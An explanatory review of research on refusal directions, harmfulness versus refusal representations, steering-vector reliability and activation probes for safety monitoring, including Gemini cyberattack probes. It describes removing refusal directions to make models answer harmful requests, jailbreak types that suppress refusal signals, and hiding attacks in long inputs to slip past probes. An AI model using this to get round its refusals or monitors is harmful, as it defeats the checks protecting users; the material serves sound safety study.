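The direction might represent refusal, harm or danger. Arditi and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish these, because the harmful instructions were also the ones the models normally refused. They acknowledged that "the semantic meaning of these directions remains unclear". They described the paper as an existence proof, which left open how many other such directions there were.

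### From a line to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions by using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and, leaving the model fixed, repeatedly made small changes to the vector that reduced an error. The error measured how far the vector was from meeting three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model decline harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. Vectors found this way controlled refusal at least as well as the difference in means on most measures and did less damage to the model's other behaviour. The drop in TruthfulQA score, for example, was 40 per cent smaller on average.

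They then trained several perpendicular vectors together and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to meet the same targets. They excluded negative weights because these would let one vector counteract another. The allowed mixtures form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them, and with three it resembles the corner of a room.

Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that the whole cone worked, not just its edges. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. Larger models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more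 dimensions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120 dimensions per activation, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one has 1,536.

So there is no unique refusal direction, but a network with many refusal directions may still make only one decision to refuse. For example, a network might refuse whenever x + y is above 4.5, which is a single decision based on one sum. It refuses the request about the neighbour's lock, at (4, 3), because the sum is 7. Removing the x-direction leaves (0, 3) and removing the y-direction leaves (4, 0), and the network complies in both cases. Adding 5 to either coordinate of the request for a Sunday walk, at (1, −1), raises the sum to 5 and causes a refusal. The x-direction, the y-direction and every direction between them are therefore each "necessary and sufficient" in the sense of Arditi and colleagues.

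Changing an activation along one direction can also affect a perpendicular direction, because later layers compute from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer examined. Unlike orthogonality, this condition depends on what the network does after a direction is removed. When they added it to the training targets, they still found several directions that controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and removing four or more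 had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Changing the wording of a prompt could also suppress one of these directions, so it wasn't merely an artefact of editing activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their experiments are good evidence for several separate contributions, but these could still feed a single decision, like x and y in the invented network. The search was also biased towards similarity, because all the directions were trained to produce the same target responses, which the researchers had generated by steering with the original difference in means.

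### Eleven kinds of refusal

Both studies treated refusal as a response to harm, but chat models also decline when a question is incomplete, when a request involves audio they can't process, or when the user addresses them as if they had a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each kind, they took 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones, and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations just before the reply.

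| Prompts used | Cosine with the general safety direction (Gemma) | Refusals left after removing a safety direction (Gemma / Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 1.00 | 11% / 15% / 2% |
| Requests with safety concerns | 0.66 | 15% / 43% / 17% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% / 2% / 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% / 11% / 4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% / 4% / 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 6% / 4% / 2% |
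| Prompts from a test of over-refusal | 0.63 | 4% / 30% / 6% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% / 40% / 47% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% / 11% / 15% |
| Indeterminate requests | 0.31 | 45% / 49% / 28% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% / 38% / 28% |

The cosine between the directions for two different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because fresh samples of the same kind gave directions with average cosines above 0.95. The safety-related kinds formed one cluster, and the four kinds at the bottom of the table formed another.

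Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. They tested 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group wrong. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100 per cent of those it should answer, whichever direction they used. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen, but the one for incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and did almost nothing in Qwen. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob for refusal.

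Directions are hard to compare when the model refuses nearly everything, so the results at lower strengths matter more. At less than a third of the strength that produced near-total refusal, steering along the professional-advice direction made Gemma refuse 82 per cent of the benign prompts, compared with only 38 per cent for the incomplete-request direction. But the directions differed mostly in how much strength they needed. Steering along the crime direction brought over-refusal to 66 per cent, as did steering at twice the strength along the direction for treating the model as a person. Refusal of the prompts that should be refused was then 98 and 100 per cent respectively, so the trade-off between the two kinds of refusal was nearly the same.

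The directions changed the form of the refusals. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for treating the model as a person produced the reply "I am not capable of stealing money from an old lady". Steering along the incomplete-request direction produced a reply that it didn't understand the question. Under the first direction, all of Gemma's classified refusals cited the model's own limitations. In Llama and Qwen, the most common justification under the same direction was still safety, so the link between direction and refusal style was weaker in those models.

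These differences could come from the prompts' topics, such as crime or audio transcription, rather than the kind of refusal. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities increased the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites the other way each shifted only 4 to 7 of 50 refusals towards safety, and the remaining two rewrites didn't work. The directions track something besides topic, but this test doesn't cleanly separate it from topic.

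Removing a direction derived from safety prompts eliminated most safety refusals but typically left roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the non-safety refusals, as the last column of the table shows. The pattern is clearest in Gemma, whose behaviour the researchers used to choose the test prompts. Llama, by contrast, kept 43 per cent of its refusals in one safety group but only 11 per cent of its refusals of incomplete requests.

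Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from a mixture of kinds of refusal eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, depending on the model, and take this as evidence of a shared component. According to their appendix, these figures come from the best of several ways of choosing the prompts, and for Qwen all the prompts came from a single dataset. Ordinary mixtures eliminated only 35 to 46 per cent on average. The kinds of refusal probably share a component, but estimates of how much refusal it accounts for depend heavily on how the prompts are chosen.

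Joad and colleagues also measured the overlap using sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries are called latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents at each of three layers by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At the middle layer, the top 1,000 latents for any two kinds had between 767 and 977 in common. The paper gives 893 as the number common to all 11 kinds, which can't be right if two of the lists share only 767. Lists this long may also include many latents that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

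A more informative test used only the ten highest-ranked latents for each kind. Steering with them also increased both refusal and over-refusal, while random latents had much weaker effects. Joad and colleagues interpret the shared latents as a reusable core, and they also find more specialised latents, such as those for targeted abuse, exact predictions of the future and audio transcription. Some shared latents changed their apparent meaning between datasets. One seemed to represent requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but requests for unsupported media in the data on the model's abilities.

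### Harmful, refused, or both?

All these directions come from prompts that differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the model's mistakes. They defined one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. They then tested which cluster was closer to the activations from harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

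At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together even if the model went on to answer them. But at the last token of the template, just before the reply, answered requests clustered together whether or not they were harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

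Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions had different roles. Zhao and colleagues instead told the model what a user wanted, such as to bake a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so judging the request harmful and refusing it called for opposite words. For the cake, the unsteered model said "No". Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered model said "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

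The test shows that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word associated with refusing. A reader of the study's LessWrong post objected similarly that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by directly eliciting words that express refusal. If so, the name "refusal direction" may overstate what it does.

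Zhao and colleagues' findings on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, don't rely on this test. Some successful jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the activations still indicated harm. They used the harmfulness clusters to build a detector that correctly classified 75 per cent of persuasive jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they retrained a model to accept harmful requests.

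They found that harmfulness directions vary across types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the high cosine similarities that Joad and colleagues found between their hate-speech and crime directions, which they measured just before the reply, where the refusal signal should dominate.

### Does the direction hold the model's safety?

One reading of this research is that a single direction encodes the model's safety. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar, 2026) comes close to this view, describing current alignment techniques as creating a steerable "safety axis" that is both a vulnerability and a tool for defence. The other reading is that the direction only determines whether the model declines, while other parts of the activation represent the reasons for declining. If refusal fails, the information that a request is harmful should also weaken under the first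 reading, but it can survive under the second.

The first reading has some support in the middle layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B. The two were most closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The separation appeared in all five model families studied. Whether harmfulness and refusal are separate therefore depends partly on the layer, and someone who looked only at layer 12 could reasonably mistake them for one thing.

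In a late layer, different types of successful jailbreak affected the activations differently. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, and disguising a request as code suppressed both. Rewording a request suppressed the harmfulness signal, but the model complied even though the refusal direction stayed active. This last result is hard to explain under either reading, since a high projection on the refusal direction should have meant a refusal. Chua and colleagues also found signs of harmfulness in the activations while the model was writing a harmful answer, even when the activations for the prompt had shown none.

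They then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests. This made jailbreaks succeed between four and five times less often on average in the two main models, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. We would expect this result under the second reading, because the training was meant to repair a broken link between detecting harm and declining. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals, so we can't attribute the improvement to repairing the link alone.

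*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing 18 base models with the chat models built from them. In each layer of these models, an attention update brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward (MLP) update processes each token separately. Weng and colleagues trained probes to read harmfulness from each update. They also converted the activations before and after each update into word probabilities to measure how much the update favoured refusal words over compliance words.

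Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and further training didn't systematically improve detection. But the MLP updates pushed more strongly towards refusal on harmful prompts in all 18 chat models than in their base versions. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23 per cent of this push in the base models and 64 per cent in the chat models. In six models that write out their reasoning before answering, probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, but a strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer.

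These measurements are correlational, but Weng and colleagues also ran interventions. Altering early attention updates shifted the network's tendency to refuse, and restoring later MLP updates to their original values undid much of the shift. So at least part of the path from harmfulness to refusal runs through those MLP updates. They still measured refusal by words, so their results can't distinguish a decision to decline from a tendency to say "sorry".

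*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found the same dissociation across languages, with harmfulness often still readable in languages where the model fails to refuse.

These results favour the second reading. Models contain information about harm before they are trained as assistants, and this information often remains when refusal fails. The "single direction" described well how easily an outsider can control refusal, but it did not capture everything that leads a model to refuse. The second reading is also too simple. Several directions contribute to refusal, refusals unrelated to safety partly survive the removal of a safety direction, and harmfulness seems to have different directions for different risks.

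The surviving information about harm isn't a better candidate for the model's values either. A criminal can know that a plan is harmful and still carry it out. Even if base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, that ability alone doesn't make a model safe.

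## What successful steering does and does not prove

In the refusal experiments, several quite different vectors made the same model refuse, and they can't all be the one direction in which the model represents refusal. Researchers still often infer that if adding a vector v makes a model's answers more honest, v must be "the honesty direction". The mathematics of steering gives a general reason to distrust this inference. Another reason is that, in experiments, vectors that work on average often have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual inputs.

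### Many vectors, one effect

Let h be the activation at the steering layer, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns h into a score for every possible next token. Steering replaces F(h) with F(h + αv). If the added vector is small,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how fast each score changes with each coordinate of h. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether the outputs determine v. Suppose some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

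J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + βv₀ have the same effect. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same observations.

Two vectors can point in nearly opposite directions and steer identically. Suppose a network has three coordinates and two outputs, and J passes on the first two coordinates and drops the third. Adding any one of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) changes the outputs by (1, 0). Yet the cosine similarity of the first two vectors is 1/√26, or about 0.2, and that of the last two is −0.92.

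A steering vector computed as a difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, so it could easily include a useless third coordinate. If the harmful prompts are longer and the third coordinate tracks length, the vector will include that coordinate whether or not later layers use it.

How far this applies to real models depends on whether such a v₀ exists. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations of 4,000 numbers, J has far more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee one. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't guarantee one in their formal assumptions either, but they expect many because a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than the size of its vocabulary suggests. However, they count a direction as invisible if its effect is below a small threshold, such as a ten-thousandth of the strongest, so a long enough step along one could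 still change the output noticeably.

J also changes from prompt to prompt. If another prompt's J passed on the first and third coordinates, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would have different effects on that prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if their difference is invisible on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that collecting more prompts doesn't help tell vectors apart if all the prompts share the same invisible directions, but they didn't measure whether prompts share them.

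Counting equations leads to much the same conclusion without assuming that any directions are invisible. Most steering experiments record one number per prompt, such as how strongly the model prefers the desired answer. For a small steering vector v, the change in that number is g · v, where g lists how fast the number changes with each coordinate of h. A test on 500 prompts gives 500 such equations, but a vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 unknowns, so at least 3,596 dimensions remain undetermined, however well the vector works.

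Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument is about coordinates. Suppose somebody multiplied the first coordinate of every activation by 3 and changed the next layer's weights to divide it by 3. The network would behave exactly as before, but the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. They concede that this requires changing the model's weights, so it doesn't give users of a finished model a second steering vector. It is also harder to do in a language model than in their simple example, because language models rescale each activation by its overall size before a layer uses it. Still, the argument is a reason to be cautious about conclusions that rest only on the angle between two directions.

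### A test with random perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each, such as a request for a formal message about technology and a request for a casual one. They added a random perpendicular component to each vector while keeping its length about the same. They then steered the models on 100 new prompts with the original and altered vectors. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, mainly by looking for words typical of the trait.

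The two versions scored almost equally. The average Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Researchers usually treat anything under 0.2 as negligible. The paper presents this as confirmation that the vectors are interchangeable.

Another of its results makes this hard to accept. Steering with the random perpendicular component alone scored 96 to 101 per cent as high as steering with the original vector. It would be strange if almost any direction in a space of thousands of dimensions made text formal. More likely, the steering was too weak to change the style much, or the scoring was too crude to detect the change. Venkatesh and Kurapath also predicted that the scores of the two versions would correlate highly across prompts, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41.

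The experiment also didn't really test the derivation. The paper estimates that only 20 to 25 per cent of a random perpendicular component is invisible to the later layers. It suggests that the rest changes the scores of many words in no consistent way. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the paper's style score can detect. The algebra is sound within its limits, and this experiment adds little to it.

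### What would single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions that could restore uniqueness, apart from the vector's length.

One is that the vector is sparse, meaning that nearly all its coordinates are zero. Of all the vectors (1, 0, c) in the example, (1, 0, 0) has the fewest non-zero entries, so a method that selects the sparsest vector would return it. This is correct only if the true vector is sparse and J roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. The J in the example fails the second requirement because it maps (0, 0, 1) to zero. If the true vector were (1, 0, 5), the method would still return (1, 0, 0), with no indication of the error.

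If the activation is a sum of statistically independent traits, a standard technique called independent component analysis can recover each trait's direction, provided that no more than one of the traits follows a bell curve. But the traits researchers want to steer are often not independent. For example, formal writing also tends to be polite.

The third assumption is that a concept's vector stays the same across settings while incidental features, such as prompt length, change. The fourth is that the vectors found at successive layers are consistent with each other, as they should be if each layer passes the concept on to the next. Each of the four assumptions is enough to identify the vector according to the paper's main text, but its appendix includes thequalification that these two narrow the choice without guaranteeing a unique answer.

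### How often steering fails

Even if uniqueness doesn't matter, a vector that represents a concept should have a consistent effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of two-choice questions about personality, sycophancy and other traits, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added the difference-in-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait, and fitted a line whose slope is the steerability. A question with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", because adding the vector weakens the model's preference for that answer.

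In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The average slope can hide this. If 60 per cent of questions have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8 and the vector seems to work.

Part of the variation between questions had nothing to do with the trait. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", stood for the trait equally often. The vectors were still more effective when the desired answer was a particular letter or word, which varied by dataset. This effect explained much of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

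The same study also provides some of the better evidence for steering. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts encouraging or discouraging the trait, and vectors that had worked well on the original prompts usually still worked. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Traits that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. However, vectors carried over less well to prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently than it had on the original ones, which matters because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

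Tan and colleagues explain in an appendix why successful steering on familiar prompts proves little about how a model represents a concept. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a direction that works near the training prompts shows only local linearity. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that the same direction carries the concept everywhere. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a research overview, adds that most steering methods are trained and tested on datasets made for them. Such tests are the least likely to reveal that a direction works only locally.

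### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun used 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B to look for signs in the training activations that a steering vector would fail. Two measures predicted how well a vector would work.

The first is directional agreement. Braun takes the cosine between each training example's difference in activations and the steering vector, which is the average of those differences. In the graph-paper example, the step from the question about one's own lock to the one about the neighbour's is (3, 1), and its cosine with v is 0.95. For the six most steerable datasets, the individual differences mostly pointed the same way as the average. For the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average.

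The second is separability, measured by an index called d′. It projects both groups of activations onto the steering direction and divides the distance between their averages by their typical spread:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2).

For the eight prompts on graph paper, the group averages are 5.8 and 0.8 and the variances are 0.5 and 1.1, so d′ = 5 / √0.8, or about 5.6. The groups don't overlap, as in Braun's most steerable datasets. In the least steerable datasets, the groups overlapped heavily.

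Across the 36 datasets, both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average size of the steering effect and with the share of anti-steerable questions. They also take little compute, since they need only the activations used to build the vector. But they compare whole datasets in one model, so they can indicate that a vector is unreliable but not which questions will be anti-steerable.

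Getting the same vector from fresh data is a much weaker sign. With 150 examples, most datasets gave a vector whose cosine similarity to the 500-example vector was above 0.95. The more steerable datasets needed fewer examples to reach that level, but an average eventually stabilizes even when the vectors being averaged point in different directions.

Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included a filled-in answer, an instruction and five worked examples. Vectors for the same trait often pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors from all seven kinds of prompt had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions. The similar performance of these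 different vectors is better evidence than the random-vector test that a trait's steering vector is not unique, because the traits responded to steering and the vectors came from methods people might actually use.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the trait. Tan and colleagues had considered this explanation too, but also suggested that some datasets might be too small or too poor, or that one label might cover several traits that the model represents separately. Any of these problems would produce scattered differences and overlapping groups, so Braun's measures can't be used to distinguish them. A failed vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for the trait.

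### Curvature

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation of these failures by measuring how the effect of steering changes when the steering vector is altered slightly. In a few "sharp" directions, a tiny alteration changes the output greatly and erratically, while in "flat" directions it makes little difference. To find the sharp directions, they computed the second derivatives of a measure of the model's behaviour with respect to the steering vector and identified the directions of greatest curvature.

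Only 1 to 5 per cent of an ordinary steering vector's squared length lay in the sharp directions. Azizi and colleagues removed that part and compared the original and trimmed vectors on written answers in 25 combinations of model, task and layer. The trimmed vector did better in all 25. For positive sentiment in one layer of Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. On sycophancy, where the original vector tended to make the models less honest, trimming mainly reduced that loss of honesty.

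The angle between two vectors is a poor guide to how similarly they steer. The trimmed vector steered quite differently from the original, although their cosine similarity was above 0.97, and in the earlier example two nearly opposite vectors steered identically.

Azizi and colleagues also report that steering with only the sharp part reversed the intended behaviour on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Some of this probably reflects the model's original preference. Their measure counts an input as reversed if the steered model prefers the wrong first word, even if it already did so before steering, and vectors restricted to random directions usually scored 60 to 86 per cent. The comparison of written answers is stronger evidence that curvature contributes to failure.

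Their results also complicate the argument about invisible directions. The later layers barely respond to the flat directions, so Venkatesh and Kurapath would treat these directions as nearly irrelevant. Yet when Azizi and colleagues kept only the flat part of a vector and stretched it to the original length, it was the most reliable version in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. A direction that looks negligible under a linear approximation can matter a lot when the step is long.

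### What steering still shows

Supporters of steering can accept nearly all of this. A vector that makes answers politer is useful even if other vectors do the same, just as the refusal direction was useful before anyone knew how many others there were. Success on new prompts is also evidence of some shared structure, because a vector can't keep having the same effect unless the later layers respond to it in a similar way each time. This success is harder to get by accident than success on the training prompts. When there are fewer training prompts than dimensions, there is almost always some vector that has the desired first-order effect on all of them.

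Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found such structure in a case study of refusal. They derived vectors from the difference in means, from training on example answers, and from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. To find the parts of the network that carried each vector's effect, they steered the model while holding most connections between components at their unsteered values. Letting about a tenth of the connections change preserved 85 per cent of the effect.

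The sets of connections for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and the set found for one vector carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets twice as large preserved less than 10 per cent of the effect. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect. The methods agreed on some of the coordinates that mattered.

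We would expect this if the vectors differed mainly in parts that later layers hardly use, like the third coordinate in the example. If so, the three methods agree on something real, which is better described by a vector's effect on later layers than by the vector itself. But the shared connections may be part of how the model produces any refusal, in which case every vector that causes refusals would have to use them. They don't show that the three vectors represent the same reason for refusing. Comparing the shared connections with those used to steer an unrelated behaviour would show how many are specific to refusal.

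A claim that a model represents a concept along v therefore needs more than a change in behaviour. Several further findings would support it:

- The vector works on new topics, wordings and formats, and few individual inputs move the wrong way.
- Random vectors of the same length, and vectors for unrelated concepts, fail to produce the same change.
- Vectors built from other data and by other methods have the same effect on later layers, whatever the angle between them.
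- The model's ordinary activations vary along v with the concept. Exchanging only that component between two prompts, at values the model normally produces, also exchanges the behaviour that depends on the concept.
- The vector changes other tasks that depend on the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone. Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm was a test of this kind.

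## Safety as a boundary: classifiers that read activations

A developer who only wants to detect dangerous requests can train a probe instead of steering the model. Probes often classify familiar data almost perfectly but fail badly on new data. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because networks have no general boundary around harm or because probes often find the wrong one.

### How to train a probe

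Training starts with labelled prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, for example, and "How can I kill a person?" isn't. Tsatsos ran each prompt through a model, averaged the activations of its last eight tokens at one layer, and rescaled every coordinate to have the same spread. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector w and an offset b that turn an activation x into a score and a probability of harm:

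s = w · x + b, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

On the graph paper used earlier, take w = (1.6, 1.2), which is twice v, and b = −6.6. The scam email at (5, 2) scores 3.8, which gives a 0.98 probability of being harmful. The request for a new bank card at (2, 0) scores −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss. Each prompt's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to its assigned label. The scam email adds 0.02. If somebody had labelled the bank-card request harmful, it would add 3.4. Doubling both w and b would reduce the loss without moving the boundary, so training usually includes a penalty on long weight vectors.

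The last step is to choose a probability threshold. At 0.5, the boundary is the line where s = 0. Raising the threshold to 0.99 moves the line parallel to itself towards the harmful side, so the classifier doesn't flag the scam email.

The classifier's boundary is a surface fitted to labelled examples. With 450 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new prompts is informative. Even if the classifier is accurate on new prompts, the model's later layers may divide the space in a different place.

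### The case for probes

Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, and they can classify a prompt before the model writes a word. They can also keep working on later models built from the one they were trained on. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's answers. The difference in means between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If two classes are far enough apart, a boundary between them still works when the gap shrinks a little. A rotation by an angle θ should leave a share cos θ of the gap, or 82 to 86 per cent in the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent.

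Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed one recipe for detecting and steering many concepts, and later published it in *Science* as "universal steering and monitoring". At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f that scores an activation by its distance from labelled examples. They then calculate the gradient of f at each of the n training points, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and average the products of these gradients with themselves:

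M = (1/n) Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ.

They then use M to measure distances again, which gives more weight to differences along influential directions, and repeat the process. The leading eigenvectors of M, the directions along which the prediction changes most, are the layer's concept vectors. This method can find a direction that a simple average would miss. In the earlier example with a bomb-disposal exam, harmful requests occupied a strip with harmless ones on either side. The gradient points along v on one side of the strip and along −v on the other. These gradients cancel in an average, but the product of −v with itself equals the product of v with itself, so M still identifies v.

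To detect a concept, the method projects the activation at each layer onto that layer's concept vectors, combines the results into one list, and trains a final classifier on it. To steer the model, it adds a concept vector at every layer.

The method did well on seven benchmarks for invented facts, harmful requests, toxicity and untruthful content. On HaluEval, which tests for invented answers, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 65.2 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o when asked directly. Logistic regression at the best single layer reached 92.8 per cent, so combining layers added little there. Combining layers helped more when the researchers took directions learned from question answering and used them to detect invented content in general. Accuracy then rose from 71.0 per cent with single-layer logistic regression to 84.6 per cent with the best combination.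 UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports the team's conclusion that models "know more than they express in responses".

The probes had an advantage over GPT-4o, though, because they were trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The result can depend on which detector the probes are compared with. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes beat a detector that matched 16 patterns of refusal wording by an average of 0.385 AUROC. They beat the best dedicated safety classifier for detecting harmful requests by 0.018, and trailed the best one for predicting harmful answers by 0.010.

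### Google's probes for Gemini

The most practical evidence comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a hard test because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

Their simplest probe scores every token in a prompt and averages the scores. They trained it on short prompts, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request in a large codebase. Suppose 100 attack tokens score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens the average is 4.5, but with 899,900 it is about −1. The probe misses the attack in the longer prompt, even though the boundary and the score of each attack token are the same in both.

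Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this. A MultiMax probe has several learned vectors, finds the highest-scoring token for each, and adds up those scores. But long inputs then cause false alarms, because a harmless codebase can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any of them can score high by accident. One version with 20 vectors flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long inputs. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues settled on the "max of rolling means", which calculates a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token.

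| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Max of rolling means | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
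| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 designs. The search produced probes resembling MultiMax.

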